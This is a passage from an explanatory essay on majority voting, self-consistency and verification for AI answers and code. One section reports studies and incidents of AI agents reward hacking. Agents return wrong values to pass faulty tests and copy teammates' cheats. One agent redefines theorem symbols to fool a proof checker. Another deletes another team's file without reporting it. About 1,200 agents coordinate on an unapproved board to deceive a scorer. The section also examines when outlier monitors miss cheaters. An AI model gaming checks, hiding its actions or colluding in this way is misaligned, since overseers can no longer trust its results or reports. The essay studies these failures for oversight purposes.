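| 5 | 84% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.5% | 79% |

The model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 97% if the most common answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 1.5% if the second most common answer is correct. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, because the reward depends only on how the samples compare with one another.

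The last column shows why the damage may be hard to undo. Before training, almost every batch of 16 samples contains the runner-up, so a verifier could pick it out if it is correct. After ten updates, most batches don't contain it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of failure and criticizes earlier work for overlooking how it develops during training.

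If training on majority-vote answers affected each question separately, it would raise the accuracy of single samples only to that of the original vote. In practice, an update for one question also changes the answers to others, so accuracy can end up higher or lower than the vote's.

A wrong label does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered, an effect that *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose 10% of samples are right, 15% share one wrong answer, and the other 75% are wrong in different ways. The vote makes the shared wrong answer the label, but the 75% still get a reward of 0, so three-quarters of the rewards are correct. However, every reward of 1 goes to the shared wrong answer. As that answer becomes more common, fewer samples are wrong in other ways, and the share of correct rewards shrinks.

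*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Majority voting is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where developers are also most likely to lack an answer key.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a small model trained on the 2025 AIME problems with its own majority answers as labels. Nearly all of those labels were wrong. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. This is an extreme case, because the model's accuracy was probably low to begin with. Using more samples per question made training steadier on another set of problems, but it can't correct a label when the model's most common answer is wrong.

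The proposed fixes mostly add information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, and *TRUER* corrects the rewards with a separate model trained on problems with known answers.

### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a related method called internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of labels across many questions in which each label is easy to predict from the others, rather than for agreement among several answers to one question. In the version for large datasets, a model first labels every item, and the software resolves any contradictions. The software then divides the items into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has the model relabel the remaining group. After doing this for every group, it trains the model on the new labels and repeats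 the process.

On several tasks, including judging whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the true ones. The quantity that the method tries to increase is:

Mutual predictability = Σ log₂ P(label of an item | labels of all the other items)

The sum over all the items is 0 if each label is certain given the rest, and becomes more negative as the labels become harder to predict. With 100 items, it is about −15 if the model gives each label a probability of 90%, and about −74 at 60%.

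The method combines the two signs of a mistake that the Stanford bug detectors used, rarity and contradiction. Suppose a model labels solutions as correct or incorrect but gets every label backwards. The labels might still be easy to predict from one another. But if two solutions to the same sum give different wrong answers, the model will label both as correct, when at most one can be. A rule against such contradictions can expose the reversal. It can't expose a consistent bias toward longer explanations if the model never labels two different answers to the same question as correct.

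Labels can also support each other without any other evidence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with coherence, which is calculated by predicting each label only from the ones before it. Suppose two labels always match, but the model gives "both true" and "both false" a 50% chance each. Mutual predictability is 0, the best possible score, because each label is certain once the other is known. Coherence is −1, because the first label has a probability of only 50%, and log₂ 0.5 is −1. Coherence therefore reflects the model's uncertainty, but both measures still give "both true" and "both false" the same score.

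### Agents that behave unlike their peers

Someone who supervises thousands of AI agents can't read everything they do, and may look only at those that behave unusually. This works if most agents behave well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how one agent's reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) affects other agents.

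Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test or report the problem, whereas a cheating agent made its program return the wrong value.

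When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With three OpenAI models, one accepted cheat in that record was enough to make most agents cheat.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
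| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Out of 100 GPT-4.1 agents that had seen one accepted cheat, about 86 would cheat and 14 would not. A monitoring tool that flags unusual behavior would report the honest agents. Their test results would make them look even worse, because an honest program fails a test that the cheating programs pass.

Most agents still copied a cheat when an automatic label marked it as rejected. But after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw one cheated. Vaid rightly emphasizes that this is still far too many, but it leaves cheaters in the minority, so a search for unusual behavior could find them.

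Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after they could first see a cheat. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. So a cheater could be unusual in the whole network but ordinary among its neighbors, and whether a detector flagged it would depend on which group it was compared with.

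Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Five Claude agents that reported the test would be unusual in a team with 95 Luna agents that cheated.

### When one model usually cheats

A model can also cheat often without any bad example. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for models at both ends of the ranking. The table converts some of the rates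 into runs per 1,000.

| Model | Cheating runs | Honest runs | Runs that a detector of rare behavior would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 992 | The 8 cheating runs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 959 | The 41 cheating runs |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 920 | The 80 cheating runs |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 491 | The 491 honest runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 372 | The 372 honest runs |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, the detector would flag all the honest runs and none of the cheating ones. This assumes that the detector can tell the two kinds apart and that the cheating runs look alike. If agents cheated in many different ways, honest behavior might still be the most common single pattern. The rates are also uncertain, and Grok 4.7's rate is so close to 50% that either kind of run could be in the majority if Gray Swan repeated the test.

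Comparing runs from several models would help. If a supervisor pooled 1,000 runs from each of the five models, about 25% of them would be cheating runs, and the detector would flag those instead. But a company that uses only Gemini 3.8 Flash wouldn't have runs from other models to pool.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how consistently a model cheats in each one. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8% could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a detector that compared runs of the same scenario would flag nothing.

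It also matters whether a supervisor counts agents or their outputs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven statement trivially true and got it past the proof checker. The platform saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. A minority of the agents cheated, but in one run nearly half the accepted proofs came after the trick appeared. According to tbreak, the group solved 37 problems honestly in that run before the trick helped it clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

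About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or protested in some other way, so there were more objectors than cheaters. A search for unusual agents could have flagged both groups, and a person would have had to read what they did to tell them apart.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. That may be why there is no evidence that any of them tried to report the others, and an agent that did would have been an exception on the board.

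## Can a better voting rule recover a correct minority answer?

A language model answered the question "Who is the author of Intensity?" 99 times. It named Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* to illustrate a common problem, in which the right answer is among the samples but the vote doesn't select it.

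A rule that uses only the vote counts can't solve this problem. Two questions could have the same counts, with 47 votes for the leading answer and 42 for the runner-up, but the runner-up could be right on one and wrong on the other. A rule that picks the runner-up on the first question must also pick it on the second. If all 99 samples agree, there is no other answer to pick.

Drawing more samples makes matters worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the right answer has probability p₁ and a wrong answer has a higher probability pₖ, the chance that a vote over N samples returns the right answer is at most:

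e^(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²)

With probabilities of 42% and 47%, the limit is about 25% for 1,000 samples and less than 0.1% for 5,000.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no rule is more accurate on average than a majority vote if all voters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. A better rule therefore needs information that the votes don't contain.

| Rule | Information it adds | When it fails |
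|---|---|---|
| Weighting by confidence | How certain each voter is | Voters are as confident when wrong as when right |
| The surprisingly popular rule | How voters expect others to vote | Nobody both knows the answer and expects to be outvoted |
| Weighting or choosing voters by their record | How often each voter was right before, and which voters made the same mistakes | The record is too short or comes from different questions |
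| Reading the reasoning | What voters wrote to support their answers | All voters make the same mistake |

### Weighting votes by confidence

Suppose two voters answer yes to a question, each with 60% confidence, and a third answers no with 90% confidence. If these figures are accurate and the voters' mistakes are independent, the best weight for a vote with confidence c is:

w = ln(c / (1 − c))

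The two yes votes get a weight of 0.41 each and the no vote gets 2.20, so no wins, with an 80% chance of being right. But if the voter who chose no is right only 60% of the time when it claims 90%, yes is the better answer and the weighting has made the result worse.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested two measures of confidence on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They drew 128 samples on each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and split them into 16 groups of eight, and each group voted for its most common answer. When they measured confidence by the model's own estimate of whether an answer was true, the most confident quarter of the groups were right 32% of the time, below the average of 35%. When they measured it by how closely the eight samples agreed, the top quarter were right 59% of the time. They think the poor self-assessment may be specific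 to a small model sampled with a lot of randomness.

Stated confidence can also reflect how popular a model predicts its answer will be. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that confidence tracked this predicted popularity almost as closely as it tracked accuracy, and that models predicted other models' answers much better than they predicted whether their own were correct. Weighting votes by such confidence strengthens widespread mistakes.

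Marina and colleagues describe an earlier confidence-weighting method, which weights each sample by the model's estimate of how likely it is to be correct. The method matched the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average. This saves computing time, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the method corrects the vote's mistakes.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule. People answer a question and predict how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes overall.

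The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect most others to get it wrong, so nearly everyone predicts a very high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table applies their idealized versions of both questions to 300 people.

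| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 200 | 200 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| Average prediction | 81.0% | 41.7% |
| Actual share of yes votes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

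For Philadelphia, the average prediction is (200 × 85.7% + 100 × 71.4%) / 300, or 81.0%. Only 66.7% vote yes, so "no" wins with a third of the votes. The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, but the right answers differ, so a rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one wrong.

The predictions help because people in this example know that about 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. They aren't sure which is true, so their predictions fall between these two figures, while the actual vote matches one of them.

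Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement over a majority vote was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. If everyone predicts 50%, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

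In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec sums up the argument roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention."

### What happened with language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule in their study of consensus by asking the five models what percentage of language models would answer yes to each question. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and BoolQ, the rule's accuracy was within about five percentage points of a plain majority vote's for every model.

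They also tested the opposite rule, which picks the answer that is less popular than predicted. It was right on 80% of the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But that exam was filtered to favor questions that models get wrong, and with only two possible answers, reversing a rule that is usually wrong produces one that is usually right. Reversing GPT-OSS-120B's plain majority vote, which was right on about 9% of these questions, would have scored about 91%. On the other question sets, the opposite rule did no better than guessing, so to benefit from it, a user would have to know in advance which questions the models usually get wrong.

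The surprisingly popular rule assumes that some voters know the right answer and expect others to miss it. These models apparently had no such minority on most of the 35 questions. If 90% of samples give the same wrong answer but the models predicted that only 80% would, the rule selects that answer because it is more common than predicted.

Ai and colleagues developed a different method, called inverse surprising popularity. They use answers to many earlier questions to calculate how often one model gives a particular answer when another model does, so they need neither predictions from the models nor an answer key. The original rule takes an answer's actual support and subtracts the support expected given what the other models said. The inverse rule instead subtracts the support expected if each of the other models had said something else. Ai and colleagues prove that if mistakes are independent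 and every model does at least as well as guessing, the inverse rule gives the right answer an average lead at least as large as a plain vote does. They also prove that, under the same conditions, the original rule's average lead is no larger than the plain vote's.

One example has four models and two possible answers. Two models are always right and two guess. If the accurate models answer yes and both guessers answer no, the vote is tied. Because the accurate models always match, the original rule treats their agreement as unsurprising and picks no. The inverse rule treats the same agreement as a sign of accuracy and picks yes.

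However, two copies of a model that guesses would also always agree. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to some voters whose mistakes aren't independent, but a rule that only compares answers can't distinguish two accurate models from two copies of one model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the inverse rule raised the accuracy of four models from 89.3% to 90.0%.

### Paying for informative answers

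Peer prediction pays people for their answers without using an answer key, by comparing their answers with other people's. Simply paying for agreement would encourage everyone to give the answer they expect to be common. Prelec and colleagues describe an alternative called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays for an answer according to:

ln(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

In the idealized Philadelphia example, 33.3% vote no and the average prediction for no is 19.0%, so a no vote scores ln(1.75), or 0.56, and a yes vote scores ln(0.82), or −0.19. The method also rewards accurate predictions, which discourages people from making their favorite answer look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it.

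These payments encourage honesty, but an honest answer can still be wrong. On most of the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the wrong answer was more popular than the models predicted, so this formula would have paid more for it than for the right answer.

### Weighting and choosing voters by their record

If a voter's accuracy a is known from earlier questions, and each question has K options, Ai and colleagues show that the best weight for independent voters is:

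w = ln((K − 1)a / (1 − a))

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, and one that guesses at random gets 0. The 90% model can outvote two 60% models but not three.

Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy without an answer key, using the inverse rule's answers as a provisional one. Weighting the models' votes based on these estimates raised accuracy on MMLU to 90.4%, though the best of the four models scored 91.0% alone. On questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the gain was larger, from 17.2% to 24.8%, but about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong.

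Turkmen and colleagues looked at which models to include in the first place. They prove that if mistakes are independent, the best group consists of the most accurate models. If mistakes are correlated, a weaker model can be a better addition. They measure its value in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a true-or-false question:

New information = information about the right answer − overlap with earlier models' answers + overlap with earlier models' errors

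This version assumes that the models' errors don't depend on whether the statement is true. The last term, like CAPA, accounts for agreement between models that are both right. The table gives the formula's results for adding a second model to one that is 80% accurate.

| Second model | New information |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the first | 0 bits |
| 80% accurate, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.065 bits |
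| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.077 bits |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.182 bits |

Turkmen and colleagues tested an alternative to majority voting on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions with 12 models. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds whichever model provides the most new information. It then picks the answer that was usually right when these models gave the same combination of answers before, so a minority's answer can win.

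The best group of five models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the group of the five most accurate models. It included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only 72.9% accurate alone, because its mistakes differed from those of the OpenAI models. But a method that only penalized overlapping answers, without rewarding accuracy, chose several weak models, and its error rate leveled off at about 17.3%.

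The lookup needs many questions with known answers. Five models can produce 32 combinations of true and false answers, but 12 can produce 4,096, and the researchers had only about 6,700 questions to learn from. Many combinations were rare or missing, and accuracy fell when they used all 12 models.

### Finding where the reasoning diverges

A voting rule can also use the models' written solutions. Yang and colleagues divide each solution into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another model (the auditor) reads the steps before the split and the next few on each branch, then chooses the branch with better support. In one example where the majority was wrong, the auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes and another for counting a person who wasn't in the problem.

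The auditor might favor whichever branch was more popular, so Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which popularity did not predict correctness. They tested it separately on problems where the majority was right and problems where only a minority was.

| Method | Grade-school problems: right majorities kept | Right minorities recovered | Competition problems: right majorities kept | Right minorities recovered |
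|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| Audit of diverging steps | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Any method that can overturn a wrong majority can also overturn a correct one. On grade-school problems, the audit lost 2.7% of the correct majority answers and recovered 65.4% of the correct minority answers. It therefore gets more answers right than a majority vote unless correct majorities outnumber correct minorities by more than 24 to 1. On competition problems, the limit is about 10 to 1.

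The audit was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across several tests and ways of organizing the models. On grade-school problems, it gained 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model, which made fewer mistakes for the audit to correct. Yang and colleagues note that the audit can do little if all the models follow the same wrong reasoning.

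### How six votes can beat ten

Sakai and colleagues have each of 16 groups of samples delegate part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. A group keeps a larger share of its vote if its samples agree. The groups that receive votes keep part of them and pass on the rest, until all the weight has settled on an answer.

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose answer D and six chose answer I, which was correct. The ten had reached D by largely unrelated reasoning, while the six had reasoned alike. The D groups passed more than half of their delegated weight to the I groups, and answer I won by 8.9 to 7.1.

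Sakai and colleagues derived a condition for such reversals, using a simplified model in which all the groups on one side behave alike. If k of n groups support the majority answer and m support the minority answer, the minority wins when:

n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

Here r is the weight a group delegates divided by the weight it keeps, λ is the share of delegated weight that goes to the other side, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean the majority and the minority. In the philosophy example, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, more than the majority's four-vote lead. The condition usually predicts which answer will win, but none of its terms measure whether an answer is right.

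On an engineering question, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and delegation favored them. Measuring confidence the opposite way would have recovered the right answer, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify such questions without an answer key. They tried two automatic methods on 100 questions, and neither beat the best single setting. Giving extra weight to groups that seemed more reliable didn't help either.

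Overall, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On questions where fewer than 12 of the 16 groups agreed, it corrected 366 of the majority's wrong results and made 185 right ones wrong. The comparison favors delegation because Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong, while delegation could break the tie. They also compared it with a vote among the groups instead of all 128 samples, so some of the gain may come from recovering details that the grouping had discarded.

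It is also unclear whether an answer is more likely to be correct when the responses that give it use similar reasoning. Delegation favors such answers, but the original argument for self-consistency was that a correct answer can be reached in several different ways. Marina and colleagues trained a small program to rank answers by their popularity, length and reasoning. On questions that require combining several facts, it ranked popular answers lower if the reasoning behind them had little in common, but on mathematics problems it ranked answers higher if they were reached by independent routes. A version trained on the factual questions averaged 49.9% on mathematics, compared with 59.8% for one trained on mathematics.

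### How much of the gap these rules close

An ideal selector picks the right answer whenever at least one candidate is right, so comparing a rule with it shows how many correct answers the rule misses. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one, correcting mistakes or combining steps where necessary. The table compares some of their results with those for delegation.

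| Method and test | Majority vote | New method | Ideal selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, multiple-choice questions | 40.7% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 38% |
| Trained reader, AIME 2025, solutions from a small model | 45.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% | 27% |
| Trained reader, AIME 2025, solutions from a larger model | 78.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% | 21% |
| Trained reader, HMMT 2024, solutions from a larger model | 44.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% | 49% |

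Across four mathematics contests, including HMMT, and solutions from the two models, the trained reader closed between 19% and 57% of the gap. It needed training on both problems where the majority was right and problems where it was wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on problems where the majority was wrong, it scored 46.1% on AIME 2025, almost the same as a majority vote.

They also tried weighting each vote by a score from a separate model trained to judge mathematics. With the small model's solutions, this lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 45.9% to about 39%. When the same model answered without its usual long reasoning, the weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 18% and 19%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such scores help more when the original solutions are poor.

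An ideal selector is a hard standard to match because it also gets credit for lucky guesses. Sixteen random guesses at a question with ten options would include the right answer about 81% of the time, but nothing in the guesses would show which one was right. Even an ideal selector fails when none of the candidates is right, which was the case for about 39% of the small model's sets of eight solutions on AIME 2025.

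## What can show that a rare answer is right?

Anyone can find out who wrote *Intensity* by looking at the cover, which would name Dean Koontz even if all 99 sampled answers had been Stephen King. The votes are evidence about the model rather than the book.

Few questions are that easy to look up. But people who check code or AI answers often have evidence besides a count, such as a contradiction, an earlier repair, a written rule, a test or a proof. Without any of these, they can still check a random sample of answers by hand.

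### Contradictions in code

Two contradictory examples are enough to reveal an error, without the many examples that a count needs. In the bug that Engler and colleagues found through a false alarm, two callers of a function named "seg_alloc" tested its result in different ways, one for an error number and the other for a null pointer. They couldn't both be right, which was clear even without knowing the correct test. To tell that the caller testing for a null pointer was wrong, one also had to know that seg_alloc returns an error number when it fails.

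The researchers then looked for other disagreements of this kind. Their new checker applied the rule that if any caller of a function tests for an error number, every caller should. It covered 295 calls and led them to five bugs, all the reverse of the first. In each, the function returned a null pointer on failure, but a caller mistakenly tested for an error number. The rule favored the wrong test in these cases, but the checker still helped expose the bugs.

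A contradiction can also support a minority. Many Linux drivers supply their own version of a "write" function, which receives a memory address from a user's program. Using that address directly is dangerous because a malicious user could choose one that crashes the system or gives them control of it. Engler and colleagues found 55 versions that treated the address as dangerous and two that used it directly, so the majority was right. If the numbers had been reversed, a frequency detector would have flagged the two careful versions. A contradiction checker would still have reported the conflict, and a programmer who investigated it would have seen that the careful versions were guarding against an attack.

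### Consistency checks on AI systems

Researchers can look for contradictions in a model's answers by asking it related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this for systems whose answers people can't judge. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

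The researchers tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring a position doesn't change either player's chances. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for positions likely to cause them instead of choosing positions at random.

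A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong, so it can be a poor reason to discard either. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions, each in five versions, for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One original question says that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. A reworded version replaces the first statement with "if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions.

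That means about 346 original answers were correct and 139 sets had at least one mistake. In about 135 of those sets, the model answered the original question correctly but got a rewording wrong. Discarding every original answer that conflicted with a rewording would therefore remove about 135 right answers and at most four wrong ones. The rewordings were still useful because they exposed a weakness with negatives that the original questions did not reveal.

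Consistency can also help to compare forecasters before anyone knows what will happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election and buys bets at those odds. For 60 cents each, a gambler could sell the forecaster one bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, since both parties can't win.

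Their actual measure uses a more elaborate betting market. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for forecasts of 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the measure penalizes a discrepancy more heavily when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

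The researchers compared these profits with each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
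| The chance of "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chances of A and of "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks predicted accuracy well, and others were useless or misleading. The study included only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues note that part of the correlation arises because stronger models both do better on the checks and are more accurate.

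### Consistent answers that are false

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks without using any information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

A model can avoid contradicting itself by declining to answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave four small models 204 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the stated facts, then whether its opposite did. Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever supported both, but it took a definite position on only 7.4% of the problems, or about 15. TinyLlama took a position on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some extent on every problem. Ranking the models by consistency alone would have put Qwen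 first. Some of the problems have no definite answer, but many do.

Even a model that commits to an answer can be consistently wrong. One way to find out what a model takes to be true is to look in its internal calculations for a signal that has opposite values for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so does whether a particular person would agree with the statement. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others, and found none that was reliable across the tests. For pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, they picked a solution at random from each pair and added an irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation or a note that a character agreed with it. Performance fell, and it fell most for the most noticeable features. On statements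 by politicians and other public figures, most of the methods tended to detect political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

The coherence method, which looks for labels that fit together, has the same weakness. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to label which poem in each pair was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the quality of a poem with the sun.

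*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defends coherence by arguing that a model's original training already makes many coherent but false views improbable. This is a fair reply about conspiracy theories that contradict most of what the model has read, but it is much less convincing for mistakes that are common in the training text. The paper also argues that false ideologies eventually conflict with new observations, but those observations are evidence from outside the model.

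### Repairs and written rules

A fix for a known security hole is better evidence that the new code is right than an ordinary update is. *Inferring Crypto API rules from code changes* (Paletov, Tsankov and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning from changes, but Gao and colleagues found that ordinary updates to Android apps introduced cryptographic misuses almost as often as they fixed them.

Chen and colleagues built a tool called VulGenie that learns only from repairs of known vulnerabilities. It first separates the security fix from the other changes in a repair. The repair of GeoTools, a library for geographic data, changed 263 lines. Only 15 added security restrictions, and the main defense, an empty list of permitted functions, was in a single line.

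VulGenie then has to identify the API call that the repair protects. The changed lines contain the call in only about 23% of cases, so the tool traces where the unsafe data went in the old version and where the new defense takes effect. A language model helps write the result as a rule for when the call is dangerous and what would make it safe. VulGenie then searches other programs for the same call and reports it if an outsider could control the data and the program has no adequate defense.

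VulGenie extracted 242 rules from 150 repairs, and 198 of them were correct, a precision of 81.82%. It found ten functions in JXPath with the same underlying weakness, more than the GeoTools developers had dealt with. The resulting rules exposed two unknown vulnerabilities in another program, Convertigo. Across ten Java applications, 46 of VulGenie's 55 reports were real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

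Chen and colleagues ran a frequency-based detector, GraphiMuse, on the same applications. It found three of the 46 vulnerabilities and raised 3,256 false alarms, although it ran out of memory on two of the programs. It missed a flaw in Snail Job, a task-scheduling program that made the dangerous call only once. GraphiMuse had no other calls to compare that one with, whereas VulGenie had a rule from a repair in another project.

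VulGenie's reported recall of 100% in this test means only that it found every vulnerability that two other tools found. Nobody knows how many all three missed. The approach also can't produce a rule until somebody has discovered a vulnerability and repaired it. Even then, the repair can be hard to interpret. VulGenie got 29 of the 44 incorrect rules wrong because it couldn't obtain the source code of outside libraries.

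Experts can write rules without waiting for a repair. CrySL is a language for writing rules about the correct use of cryptographic APIs, and CogniCrypt, the tool that Gao and colleagues used, checks code against those rules. A rule applies even if only one programmer in a thousand follows it. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) say in *Example-Based Vulnerability Detection and Repair in Java Code* that users need a lot of time to learn CrySL and write the rules.

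Zhang and colleagues' own tool, Seader, instead asks an expert for two short pieces of code, one insecure and one secure. The insecure piece might create an encryption key from a value written into the program, and the secure piece from an unpredictable value. Seader works out the difference and looks for the insecure version in other code. One pair is enough because the expert has said which version is right. With rules from 28 pairs, Seader had 95% precision and 72% recall on a set of programs with 86 known vulnerabilities.

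Written rules cover only what their authors thought of, and they go out of date. CodeQL, a widely used tool with hand-maintained rules, found 18 of the 46 vulnerabilities in a test by Chen and colleagues, who attribute the misses to rules that lag behind newly disclosed weaknesses. CodeQL also raised 22 false alarms in one application because it didn't recognize a defense that the developers had written themselves.

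### Why a verifier can keep what a vote discards

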